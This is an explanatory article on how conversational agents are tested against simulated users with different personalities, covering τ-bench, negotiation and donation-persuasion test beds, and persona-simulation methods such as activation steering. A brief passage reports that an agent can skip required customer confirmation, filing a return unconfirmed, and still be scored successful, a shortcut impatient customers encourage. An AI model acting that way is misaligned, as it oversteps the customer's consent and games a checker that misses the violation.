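# Robustness of Conversational Agents to Different User Personalities

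## What it means for an agent to work for every kind of user

A conversational agent is a computer program, today usually a large language model, that talks with a person to get something done, such as changing a flight or finding a bug in code. Developers test agents on sets of tasks and publish the share of tasks completed. But people who bring the same task differ in how much detail they give without being asked and how many questions they will answer before they leave. An agent is robust to user personality if it does about equally well no matter who brings the task.

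*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, includes a rule book for an imaginary online shop. To handle a return, the agent must identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code. It must check that the order has arrived, then confirm the order number, the items to be returned and where the refund goes. The refund can go only to the original payment method or a gift card already on the account. Before changing anything, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer.

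Suppose a patient customer writes that she wants to return a blue water bottle, gives her order number and email address, and asks for a refund to the card she used. The agent looks up the order, repeats the details, gets her confirmation and files the return, all in two or three exchanges. A second customer wants the same return but starts by writing that the bottle is no good and somebody should sort it out. The agent asks who he is, and he gives a name without a zip code. It asks again, finds four orders on the account and asks which one he means, and he replies that he has already explained the problem. The agent needs to ask him more questions because he is vague, but he is too impatient to answer many. It now faces choices that never came up with the first customer. It may guess at the order, or take "just do it" as consent to a refund method it hasn't told him about. It may pass him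 to a human colleague, although the rules allow this only for requests the agent can't carry out itself, or it may keep asking questions until he leaves.

### The vocabulary of a test

The agent is the AI system under test. In most such tests, the customer is a simulated user, a language model instructed to play that role, partly because simulated users cost less than people. A language model can play the same customer hundreds of times, whereas *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) recruited people in four countries to play the customer and allowed each of them 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks.

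A persona is the description of personality, style, background or needs given to a simulated user. Researchers usually report results by persona category, a class of personas such as "impatient" or "neurotic". A user group consists of real people who share an attribute, such as the speakers of African American Vernacular English among Seshadri and colleagues' participants. How well simulated users stand in for real people depends on simulator fidelity, which is how closely they follow their personas and task facts and how closely they behave like real people.

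Comparing persona categories is fair only if each is tested on the same tasks, a design known as matched tasks. A neutral user, who has the same task but no persona, provides a useful reference. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this design with 806 tasks in six domains, including medical consultation and travel planning. In five of the domains, the neutral user and the users with personas also share the opening question and the agent's first reply, so their conversations can differ only after that reply.

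### Success and efficiency

The success rate is the share of conversations in which the agent reaches the task's goal. Average turns, the mean number of exchanges per conversation, measures efficiency. Most tests also set a turn limit, after which the conversation stops and counts as a failure.

Researchers separated success from efficiency long before language models. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) discussed two spoken agents that gave out Italian train times. One asked callers to confirm each detail with a yes or no. The other repeated the detail in its next question, for example asking when the caller wanted to leave from Merano, and relied on the caller to correct any mistake. The first agent completed more inquiries, but its conversations ran about twice as long, and there was no way to tell whether success or efficiency mattered more.

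The answer in PARADISE is to let users' own ratings settle it:

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha \cdot N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i \cdot N(c_i)$$

Here κ measures task success as the agreement between the information the agent and user exchanged and the information the task required, corrected for chance agreement. Each c is a cost, such as the number of utterances or of repairs after a misunderstanding. N puts these measures on a common scale by expressing each in standard deviations from its mean. The weights α and w come from a regression that predicts users' satisfaction ratings, so they reflect how much success and each cost contribute to satisfaction. In a worked example with invented data for sixteen callers, the cautious agent has a higher average κ (0.83 against 0.66) but a lower performance score, because repairs carry nearly twice the weight of success.

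*Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020), a survey, found that most evaluation studies follow this framework. The framework doesn't account for differences in personality, because it fits one regression over all callers and so gives them all the same weights. An impatient caller presumably minds each extra question more than a patient one does, so the two train agents could rank in the opposite order for these two callers.

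Average turns also needs care, because studies differ in how they count failed conversations. *Strength Lies in Differences!* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets a limit of 10 exchanges and defines average turns as the number needed to reach the goal, which leaves unclear how to count conversations that never reach it. The paper's figures suggest that each failure counts as 10 turns. An unmodified language model asking for charity donations succeeded in 9% of conversations and averaged 9.96 turns. If only successes counted, nearly all of them would have had to come on the last exchange. Counting failures as 10 turns means that average turns partly repeats the success rate. An agent that succeeds in four exchanges half the time and fails the other half averages seven turns under this rule, but four if failures are excluded.

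### Three recurring test beds

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In the retail tasks, the agent has the shop's rule book and software tools for reading and changing a database, while the simulated user has instructions the agent can't see. In one task, the user is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. Scoring compares the final database with the single correct outcome, here the return of the bottle and no other change, and checks that the agent's messages contain both amounts. It doesn't otherwise assess the conversation. The agent can take at most 30 actions, and each tool call counts as one.

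This scoring method is fast and objective, and it lets the customer phrase requests in any way. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can break the rules by filing a return without waiting for the customer to confirm, and still be scored as successful. Impatient customers encourage agents to take this shortcut.

A single success may be luck, so Yao and colleagues run each task several times and report pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed. For a task with n runs, c of them successful, the estimate is

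$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark's score is the mean over tasks. With six successes in eight runs, pass^1 is 75%, the ordinary success rate, and pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. (The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of programming, is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and here pass@2 would be 96%.) Two agents with a success rate of 50% can be very different to deal with. If one always solves the same half of the tasks, its pass^8 is 50%. If the other solves every task half the time, its pass^8 is about 0.4%.

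In 2024 GPT-4o, the best of twelve models in the original test, had a success rate of 61% on the retail tasks and a pass^8 below 25%. Agents have improved a great deal since. On a different set of customer-service tasks, in *PersonaChatBench*, Deng and colleagues measured scores from 23 to 94 out of 100 across 20 models.

Pass^k is of limited use for comparing users. Yao and colleagues want agents to be consistent "across different kinds of users with the same request", but their repeated runs keep the same instruction and vary only how one customer words it. The original tasks do include different personalities, such as Mei Davis, who is "in debt and sad today, but very brief", and another customer who is detail-oriented. But each customer makes a different request, so a low score for brief customers might only mean that their requests were harder.

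The benchmark has grown since 2024. τ²-bench added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also uses tools, as in a call to technical support (*MUA-RL*, 2025). According to *SEATauBench* (2026), later releases corrected the retail and airline tasks, and τ³-bench added banking and voice. τ-trait, an extension used as a test set in *CAST* (2026), gives the simulated customers personas.

The other two test beds are non-collaborative dialogues, in which user and agent want different outcomes. CraigslistBargain consists of 6,682 haggling conversations between people. He, Chen and colleagues (2018) collected them for *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* by paying online workers to play buyer and seller, using real listings from the classified-ads site Craigslist. Both know the listing price, and the buyer also gets a private target of 50, 70 or 90% of it. Either side may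 make an offer at any time, or quit without a deal. In one conversation the seller wants $275 for a ten-year-old television and the buyer's target is $192. The buyer opens at $150, the seller counters with $245 and free delivery, and they agree on $225 delivered.

Zhang and colleagues, whose agent plays the buyer, count any deal as a success and measure its quality separately with the sale-to-list ratio. This is the distance the price moved from the seller's target toward the buyer's, divided by the gap between the two targets. For the television, the ratio is 50/83, or 0.60, if the listing price is the seller's target. A negotiation that ends without a deal scores zero.

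In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired online workers at random and had one try to persuade the other to give part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. The resulting dataset, PersuasionForGood, contains 1,017 conversations. Of those asked to donate, 54% gave something. All participants had first filled in questionnaires on their personality, moral views, values and way of making decisions, so the dataset links what people did to traits measured beforehand. When a language model plays the donor, no real money is involved. Zhang and colleagues ask the simulated user after each exchange whether it would be interested in donating and count a yes as success, whereas Wang and colleagues' participants typed in an amount that came out of their own pay.

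In these two test beds, the agent succeeds when the user gives way. A seller who refuses a low price has not received bad service, so a low success rate with some persona category shows that the agent failed to adapt its tactics. This failure is different from the one the customer with the water bottle would complain about.

### Describing a personality

Zhang and colleagues built their personas from two psychological schemes. One is the Big Five, which came from studies of the words languages use to describe character and from statistical analysis of personality questionnaires. *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents* explains that the traits are called "big" because each covers many narrower ones.

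- Openness is curiosity and a readiness to entertain new ideas.
- Conscientiousness is self-control, planning and diligence.
- Extraversion is sociability, energy and assertiveness.
- Agreeableness is the wish for cooperative and harmonious relations.
- Neuroticism is a tendency toward anxiety, sadness and other negative emotions.

Real people have a score on each of these traits, and Wang and colleagues' questionnaires recorded such scores. Zhang and colleagues specified only one trait for each persona, so their "neurotic" user is much simpler than a person who scores high on neuroticism.

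The other scheme sorts people by how they make decisions. People with a directive style focus on the task and have little tolerance for ambiguity, while those with an analytical style focus on the task but tolerate ambiguity well. People with a conceptual style focus on other people and tolerate ambiguity, while those with a behavioral style focus on other people but want things to be clear. Zhang and colleagues combine five traits with these four styles to get 20 persona categories.

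They credit the styles to a 1995 paper by Scott and Bruce, which seems to be a mistake. Berisha, Shiroka Pula and Krasniqi, in *Convergent validity of two decision making style measures*, trace the four styles to an inventory by Rowe and Mason. Scott and Bruce's styles are rational, intuitive, dependent, avoidant and spontaneous. When Berisha and colleagues gave both questionnaires to 152 students, the correlations were too weak to treat the questionnaires as measures of the same thing.

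### Three questions

An agent works for every kind of user if its performance holds when the user changes. With matched tasks, researchers can test this by comparing success rates and average turns between persona categories.

A five-point gap in an agent's performance with patient and impatient customers may be caused by the agent. It may also be due to chance, if there were few conversations, or to a simulated user that expresses impatience in a way no real customer would.

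An agent can have a high average success rate and still fail most users of one kind. An agent with an average success rate of 80% may reach 80% in each of four equally large persona categories, or 95% in three and 35% in the fourth. The worst-category success rate, the rate in the category the agent serves least well, is 80% in the first case and 35% in the second.

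## How simulated users are given a personality

The simplest way to give a simulated user a personality is to describe it in the instructions. For example, τ-bench tells the model playing a customer named Mei Davis that she is sad and brief. The model then has to infer how such a customer would write. Language models are trained to be helpful and polite, so the characters they play tend to be agreeable in the same way. Researchers have since tried to rely less on the model's interpretation.

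### Written personas

Zhang and colleagues, whose agents haggle and ask for donations, had GPT-4 write their simulated users in two steps. GPT-4 first picked the trait and the decision-making style for each of the 20 persona categories, and then turned these into 300 descriptions of a person. In a test conversation, GPT-3.5 plays the user. Its prompt contains one description, the facts of the task, the conversation so far and a list of ways to resist, which comes from research on how people fend off persuasion:

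- attack the charity's credibility, or question the item for sale
- argue back with facts
- plead a personal preference, such as another charity
- ask for information, sometimes only to stall
- give a reason meant to arouse sympathy
- put off the decision
- refuse flatly

The simulated user picks from this list to suit its persona. Zhang and colleagues provide the options because language models rarely resist unless prompted. But they don't specify which kinds of resistance belong to which persona, so the behavior of a "neurotic" seller depends on how GPT-3.5 portrays neurotic people. The categories also cover only one end of each trait, so there are agreeable and conscientious sellers but no antagonistic or careless ones.

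The missing characters may be hard to simulate with language models anyway. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five models personas that fixed every Big Five trait at one end of its scale, for example introverted, antagonistic, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience. The models filled in questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted. They stayed in character least reliably when the persona was careless, antagonistic or neurotic, which Reusens and colleagues attributed largely to a bias toward socially desirable answers.

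The personas also affected traits they didn't mention. Reusens and colleagues measured consistency with an entropy score, which is 0 if all of a persona's responses get the same label and 1 if the labels split evenly. When they told Llama-3.3 70B only its occupation, its responses were about as consistently happy or sad (0.05) as when they told it which to be (0.07). Similarly, a gap between "neurotic" and "open" sellers may come partly from other traits that the model associates with those words.

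Short labels can also leave simulated users sounding alike. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of eight customer personas, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer. One version used adjectives, motives and example phrases. The other set a rate, from none to high, for each of eight style features, including hedging, politeness, questions and message length, and added rules against sounding like an assistant. They compared the simulated users' messages by their short sequences of letters, and estimated how often two conversations with the same persona were more alike than two with different personas. The adjective version averaged little better than the 50% expected by chance, while the stated rates made the personas moderately distinguishable.

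Some models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, barely responded to the change, and more capable models weren't reliably easier to steer. Konnelly and colleagues noticed that simulated users who kept to their rates didn't always sound natural. Still, an agent that does equally well with two personas has not shown much robustness if those personas write almost identically.

### Behavior modules and a tracker

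In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) specify what a difficult user does rather than who the user is. They have GPT-4.1-mini play a cooperative user like the one in τ-bench, then add modules for four behaviors. They chose these behaviors from marketing research on difficult customers and from logs of real chatbot conversations.

In the first module, a language model reads the user's goal and adds three requests that the agent's tools can't fulfil, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option.

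The digression module picks a random character from a large collection and writes a remark or question in that character's voice, unrelated to the task. It then merges this into the cooperative user's message. If the agent ignores the digression, the user complains.

An impatient user becomes more likely to have an outburst when the agent reports a failure, or when the user has supplied everything and the task still isn't done. The outburst can be abuse, a threat (of legal action, for instance) or a demand to hurry up. After the first outburst, the user stays cynical until the conversation ends.

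Incomplete messages come in two forms. The module may rewrite a full message in the style of five terse ones from real chat logs, so that a request for a train reservation becomes "Book train, 2". Or it may cut the message off at a random point, as if the user had pressed send too early.

These behaviors can make the test results misleading. Suppose the customer with the water bottle sends a message that breaks off before the order number and never gives the number later. No agent could identify the order without it, but the test would still count this as the agent's failure. A lower success rate with incomplete messages might then only mean that the simulated user often left out necessary information.

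Shim and colleagues therefore split each goal into pieces of information, such as "two people", "Sunday" and "arrive by 09:15". A tracker, which is another call to a language model, ticks off each piece when the user mentions it. Anything lost in a truncated message stays on the list. If the user tries to end the conversation while pieces are missing, another component adds them to the message. If the user tells the agent to go ahead with a booking but leaves before it can do so, an ending verifier deletes the user's signal to stop, and the conversation continues.

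After each conversation, Shim and colleagues check again that the agent received every piece, and rerun the conversation if it didn't. Of 1,230 conversations, 37 (3%) failed this check. In 18 of them the check was wrong, for example because it didn't recognize "Wi-Fi" as a mention of internet access. In ten others the missing piece would have been unnatural to say, such as a backup plan that the user turned out not to need.

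They also built a simpler simulated user whose prompt only describes the same behaviors. In a set of booking tasks, impatient users with incomplete messages conveyed all the information at the first attempt in 96% of conversations with the modules and 98% with the prompt alone. But the agent succeeded with 80% of the users built from modules and 92% of the prompted ones. The second rate is close to its rate with cooperative users, so the prompt alone made users only slightly more difficult for the agent.

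The tracker makes failures easier to interpret, but it also ensures that Shim and colleagues' users always provide all their information eventually, whereas a real impatient customer may leave before giving his zip code. Their test measures how well agents cope with bad manners and garbled messages, but not whether they can get the necessary facts from someone who is about to leave. Impatience also depends on the agent's performance, because users get angrier when an agent is slow and seldom become impatient when it is quick and competent. This is realistic, but it makes the comparison less controlled, since two agents tested with "impatient" users face different behavior.

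### Steering a model's activations

*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called TraitBasis, which changes the model's internal computation, whereas prompts and modules work through text. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called its activations. TraitBasis assumes that a trait such as impatience corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and that shifting the activations in that direction makes the model's text more impatient.

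To find the direction, the method needs four pairs of replies. The two replies in a pair answer the same prompt and have the same intent, but one is more impatient, and a person can write them by hand. The model reads each reply, and the method averages the activations h at layer z over the reply's L tokens:

$$P_i^{(z)} = \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} h_{i,t}^{(z)}$$

The trait vector is the mean difference between the more impatient and the less impatient replies:

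$$P_T^{(z)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(P_{i,\text{pos}}^{(z)} - P_{i,\text{neg}}^{(z)}\right), \qquad n = 4$$

Averaging the differences removes variation unrelated to the trait. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, one for impatience and one for message length, and the four differences were (2, 1), (1, −1), (3, 1) and (2, −1). Their mean is (2, 0), so impatience remains and length cancels out. In preliminary tests, one pair was too few, and using more than four did not improve the results further.

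While the simulated user is writing, the method adds the vector to the activations, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

$$h^{(z)} \leftarrow h^{(z)} + \alpha P_T^{(z)}$$

Combining two traits means adding their vectors, each with its own strength. The best layer to steer differs by trait, and five annotators choose it by reading conversations steered at each layer. The simulated user still receives its task as a written instruction.

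He, Kumar and colleagues compared TraitBasis, applied to the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, with three alternatives. For prompting, GPT-4.1 wrote both the persona instructions and the user's messages. For full fine-tuning, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 13,000 examples from customer conversations, labeled by trait and intensity. For LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning, they trained a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, for each trait on about 3,000 examples. The traits were impatience, skepticism, confusion and incoherence. Human annotators judged the results as follows:

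| | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | TraitBasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism (Elo rating, higher is better) | 1530 | 1561 | 1285 | 1624 |
| Annotators picked out the more intense of two conversations | 75% | 95% | 69% | 97.5% |
| Trait faded between the first and last four user messages | 94% | 66% | 86% | 23% |
| Annotators named both traits in a blend | 38% | 52% | not tested | 62.5% |

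The most important result is that prompted personas fade quickly. If a trait fades in 94% of conversations, an "impatient" user will usually be behaving like an ordinary one by the end of a long test. Traits lasted much better with TraitBasis, although they grew stronger in 52% of its conversations. He, Kumar and colleagues consider this escalation realistic, but it means that longer conversations test a stronger form of the trait.

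TraitBasis has only a small lead over full fine-tuning in realism and intensity. The Elo gap means annotators would prefer TraitBasis in about 59% of comparisons, and the gap in recognizing intensity is two pairs of conversations out of 80. With another small model, Qwen3-8B, traits faded in 63% of TraitBasis conversations and 73% of fine-tuning conversations, so much of the advantage in persistence may be specific to Llama.

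Prompts also worked poorly for blending traits. When a prompt asked for both impatience and incoherence, annotators noticed impatience in every conversation but incoherence in only 2.5%. Across all the blends, a language model used as a judge detected both traits in 70% of the prompted conversations and 22% of the TraitBasis ones, nearly the reverse of the annotators' results. He, Kumar and colleagues think the judge gave credit for keywords, which prompted users tend to repeat. The same problem could affect the many studies in which only a language model checks whether simulated users kept to their personas.

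An earlier method also kept traits separate and mixed them when needed. Ferreira, Semedo and Magalhães (2024), in *Multi-trait User Simulation with Adaptive Decoding for Conversational Task Assistants*, trained adapters for traits such as verbosity, cooperativeness and tolerance of mistakes, using dialogues based on real conversations with a cooking assistant. To combine traits, they average the probabilities that the adapters assign to the next token w:

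$$P_U(w) = \sum_i \lambda_i P_i(w)$$

The weights λ determine how much each trait counts. Drawing from this average is equivalent to picking one adapter at random for each token, so the traits alternate and don't truly merge. But separate adapters captured extreme users better than a single model trained on all the data, which made those users more average. For very talkative users, the distance between generated message lengths and those in the training data was 0.12 for the specialized adapter and 2.10 for the single model, where 0 is a perfect match. He, Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, couldn't get their adapters to combine well, and left LoRA out of the blending test.

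TraitBasis requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't use it with most commercial models. The choice of model for the simulated user affects an agent's results even when that user has no persona. When He, Kumar and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama-3.1-8B as an ordinary simulated user, the same agent's success rate changed by 5 to 11 points, rising in two domains and falling in two. Differences between persona categories are easier to interpret if the same model plays every persona and the neutral user.

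### Trait scores drawn from a distribution

Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, describe each simulated user with five numbers between 0 and 1, one for each Big Five trait. To create a population, they draw each score from a normal distribution and move any value outside the range to the nearest end:

$$t_j \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_j, \sigma_j^2), \quad \text{clamped to } [0,1]$$

A team that wants disagreeable customers can set the mean for agreeableness to 0.2, and it can add its own traits, such as patience. The system then translates each score into words on a five-level scale. Agreeableness below 0.2 becomes "competitive, skeptical, challenging", and agreeableness above 0.8 becomes "highly accommodating, conflict-averse". These phrases form the simulated user's prompt, so the personality is still a written persona and can presumably fade as other written personas do.

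The scores cover both ends of every trait, and a computer can generate hundreds of users from them. They also invite calculations that mean less than they seem to. To measure how similar two personas are, Agarwal and colleagues use weighted cosine similarity. If the two personas score a and b on trait j, and w is the weight of that trait, the formula is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_j w_j^2\, a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 a_j^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 b_j^2}}$$

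They take a cosine similarity of 1 to mean that two personas are identical, but cosine similarity compares only the proportions between scores. A user who scores 0.2 on every trait and one who scores 0.8 on every trait have a similarity of 1, although the first is withdrawn and quarrelsome and the second is outgoing and accommodating. Measuring the distance between the scores would avoid this problem.

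Translating scores into words also loses information. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from PayPal, where AgentWorld also originated. The system starts from a named profile, such as "budget-conscious", adds random noise to twelve behavioral scores and sorts each into low, medium or high. Patience scores of 0.36 and 0.69 both count as medium and produce the same instruction. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, 12% of opening messages were near-duplicates. At 0.15, 32% of traits landed in a class that did not match the profile, and a "patient" user might snap in the first message. Khedar and colleagues settled on 0.08, which left 3% near-duplicates and 15% of traits in the wrong class.

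Their system also gives the user a mood that depends on the situation. For example, a disputed charge adds 0.25 to frustration and subtracts 0.20 from trust. The mood stays fixed for the whole conversation, so the agent can't improve or worsen it.

In both systems, people choose the averages and the spread by hand. *AgentHabit* (2026) takes these partly from data. It measures how often different styles and reactions to an assistant's answers occur in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and draws its simulated users in those proportions. Taking the proportions from data matters most for average results, because if a designer decides that a fifth of the users are hostile, the average success rate depends on that decision as well as on the agent.

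A simulated user's behavior may not closely follow its personality scores. In *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas* (ICML 2026 workshop), Zhang, Ling and colleagues built simulated sellers with seven adjustable personality dimensions. They paired the dimensions with measurable features of behavior and examined how each feature changed with the score. The effect was large in 41% of the pairs (Cohen's d above 0.8, meaning the averages being compared differed by more than 0.8 standard deviations), but only 19% showed a strong linear correlation.

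The 41% is better than it sounds, since a patience score wouldn't be expected to alter every feature of a conversation. The 19% is a more serious limitation. Changing a score often changes behavior considerably, but equal changes in the score don't have equal effects. Going from 0.2 to 0.4 might do nothing, while going from 0.4 to 0.6 might do a great deal. Tests can therefore compare clearly patient users with clearly impatient ones, but a graph of success against the patience score would be hard to interpret unless the researchers also measured how impatient each user actually was.

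### Private persona cards

Personality affects what people want from a conversation as well as how they talk. In PersonaChatBench, Deng and colleagues give each simulated user a private card that lists traits and needs. For example, one customer doubts himself and wants the agent to check a fact against his order record. A patient who knows little medicine may want the agent to explain unfamiliar terms. The agent never sees the card and learns about a need only if the user brings it up. The simulated user has no access to the correct answers or the scoring rules.

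A language model later judges each need that the user expressed and the agent had a chance to address. Each need scores 1 if the agent satisfied it, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it didn't, and the conversation's score is the average. If a user has three needs, and the agent satisfies one, partly satisfies another and never learns of the third, the score is the average of the first two, or 75 out of 100. This is fair to the agent, which can't respond to a need it doesn't know about. But an agent can also score higher because a user keeps quiet, even if the user might have spoken up had the agent asked.

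Deng and colleagues also had a language model audit whether the simulated users followed their cards and kept to the facts. On average, 95.7% of conversations passed in the five domains where the audit gave a verdict. The main results include the conversations that failed the audit. The pass rate is encouraging, but it doesn't establish whether people would recognize the same personas, because a model judge badly misread blended traits in the TraitBasis study.

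Each card describes a coherent character, so it combines several attributes. One patient in the health tasks is private, short of time and new to the subject. If an agent does worse with her than with an open and well-informed patient, the test results don't show which attribute is responsible. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest changing one attribute at a time. That is easier with TraitBasis, but its simulated users have no needs beyond the task.

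### Whether a persona changes actions or only tone

A simulated user may talk like its persona but still act out of character. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tests for this with 2,460 tasks that cover 867 traits. Each persona is a profile with hundreds of attributes, and the task never mentions the attribute being tested. For example, a model playing a vegan might have to order dinner. It fails if the order contains meat, even if it writes convincingly as a vegan.

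The tasks take four forms: a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop program. In the chat, a scripted assistant keeps offering the vegan animal products, much as an agent might push a real customer toward a convenient solution. Code does about four-fifths of the checks by examining what the model selected or submitted, and a language model judges the rest.

The best of 20 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 84.7% of the tasks, and the weakest passed about half. Chat was the hardest form for 15 of the 20. To compare the forms fairly, Huang and colleagues ran six OpenAI models on 140 scenarios that exist in all four. GPT-6 Astra passed about 85% in both the questionnaire and the chat, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 86% in the questionnaire to 70% in the chat. Each model passed only 38 to 64% of the scenarios in all four forms. A model that answers a personality questionnaire in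 character may therefore drop the character when someone argues with it.

Pass rates also fell when a task tested several traits at once, from 74% to 46% for GPT-6 Luna but only from 84% to 81% for GPT-6 Astra. Most of Luna's drop could come simply from having more traits to keep. A model that keeps each trait 74% of the time, with independent lapses, would keep all three in only 41% of tasks.

These results are some evidence that persona prompts affect how simulated users behave, at least with the best current models. But more than half of the tasks concern interests such as food, sport and media, and only 58 involve the Big Five, where pass rates ranged from 60 to 85%. The models that played the users in the studies by Shim and colleagues, He, Kumar and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues in 2024 are also older than any that Huang and colleagues tested, so their personas may well have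 been less stable.

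## Negotiation and persuasion: success by personality

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues established the practice of reporting an agent's results by persona category. Their agents negotiated a price or asked for a donation, with 300 simulated users per task spread across the 20 combinations of trait and decision-making style. GPT-3.5 played the users and also judged whether buyer and seller had reached a deal, so the success rates are out of date. The differences between categories are still informative, mainly because they are hard to explain.

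### A plain agent and one with a planner

The plain agent is a language model given a short description of its task. The other agent, PPDPP, adds a planner, a small language model that reads the conversation so far and picks the next tactic from a fixed list. The haggling list has 11 tactics, such as asking a question, proposing a counter-price or hinting at a lower price without naming one. The fundraising list has 10, including an emotional appeal, a personal story and a request for a small donation meant to lead to a larger one. PPDPP then adds a one-line instruction for the chosen tactic to the prompt of the large model that writes the message.

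The PPDPP planner first learns to predict which tactics people used in the CraigslistBargain and PersuasionForGood conversations. It then trains with a simulated user, and this training reinforces the choices that lead to a deal or a donation. The simulated user is always the same, so the planner isn't trained on users who respond differently.

The planner, PPDPP, raised average success from 44% to 59% in haggling and from 9% to 32% in fundraising, but the gains varied widely by personality. In haggling, success rose from 53% to 76% with open sellers but slipped from 33% to 31% with neurotic ones, so the gap between them grew from 20 points to 45. In fundraising, the plain agent failed with almost everyone, which left little room for gaps between personalities. PPDPP raised success with open donors from 13% to 47%, but only from 10% to 12% with neurotic ones. Across nine user categories and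 five measures, PPDPP did worse than the plain agent in four of 45 comparisons, all of them with neurotic or directive users.

PPDPP's results by category were as follows. The column for completed deals is a calculation from the two columns before it.

| Persona category | Haggling: success rate | Haggling: sale-to-list ratio | Same ratio, completed deals only | Donation: success rate | Donation: average turns |
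|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 8.92 |
| Extraversion | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 8.73 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 8.90 |
| Agreeableness | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 9.85 |
| Neuroticism | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 9.78 |
| Behavioral | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 8.94 |
| Conceptual | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 9.02 |
| Directive | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 9.31 |
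| Analytical | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 9.43 |
| All users | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 9.20 |

Each user appears under one trait and one of the four styles, with about 60 users per trait and 75 per style. At these group sizes, chance is unlikely to explain the largest gaps, but it could explain the small ones. A population with more neurotic sellers would lower the averages in the bottom row.

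The results may be uneven partly because PPDPP treats different users alike. In an example from the paper, an open user doubts that her money will reach the right place, and PPDPP assures her that it will have a real impact. A neurotic user says he has children of his own to support, and PPDPP assures him that the charity is transparent about its finances, which he hasn't questioned.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the order in which PPDPP used its tactics across conversations. If PPDPP adapted to its users, this order should be more similar between two conversations with the same persona than between two with different personas. It was slightly less similar, with an average distance of 19.4 for the same persona and 17.3 for different personas. The exact figures mean little because they come from t-SNE, a method for visualizing data that distorts distances.

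Some evidence suggests that real people respond to different tactics depending on their personality. Wang and colleagues analyzed 252 of the people whom others had asked to donate. Emotional appeals were associated with more donations among extraverts, and personal questions with more donations among neurotic people. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from such a small sample.

### What a deal is worth

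A haggling agent could reach a deal every time by paying the full price, so the sale-to-list ratio matters as much as the success rate. As a formula, it is

$$\text{sale-to-list ratio} = \frac{P_{\text{deal}} - P_{\text{seller}}}{P_{\text{buyer}} - P_{\text{seller}}}$$

Here the P's are the agreed price and the two sides' target prices. In one test scenario, the seller of a road bike wants $285 and the buyer hopes to pay $142. If they settle on $200, the seller has come down $85 of the $143 between their targets, so the ratio is 0.59.

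A failed negotiation scores zero, so the average ratio equals the success rate multiplied by the average ratio in completed deals. Agreeable sellers who made a deal with PPDPP gave up much more than open ones did, even though PPDPP's overall average was lower with agreeable sellers (0.28) than with open ones (0.34). At the average ratios for completed deals, the bike would cost about $185 from an agreeable seller and $221 from an open one.

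### Why agreeable users were hard to win over

One would expect agreeable users to give way easily, yet PPDPP failed with 60% of the agreeable sellers and 82% of the agreeable donors.

Real donors showed the opposite pattern. In Wang and colleagues' data, more agreeable people were more likely to donate (p < 0.001). People who described their decisions as rational were also more likely to donate, whereas simulated users with an analytical style were among the least likely. The two questionnaires don't measure quite the same thing, however. The tests also define success differently, but that doesn't explain the contradiction. Zhang and colleagues count a promise to donate as success, and about two in five of the people who agreed to donate in Wang and colleagues' conversations gave nothing. Someone who dislikes disappointing others should find it even easier to promise money than to give it.

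Haggling is less clear-cut. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites a study by Barry and Friedman in which agreeableness was a liability when the two sides competed over a fixed sum, but not when both could gain from the agreement. Haggling over a bike is a contest over a fixed sum, so buyers should do better with agreeable sellers. The prices fit this expectation, but the success rate doesn't. The prices come only from completed deals, though, and the agreeable sellers who made deals may have been the most generous of their group.

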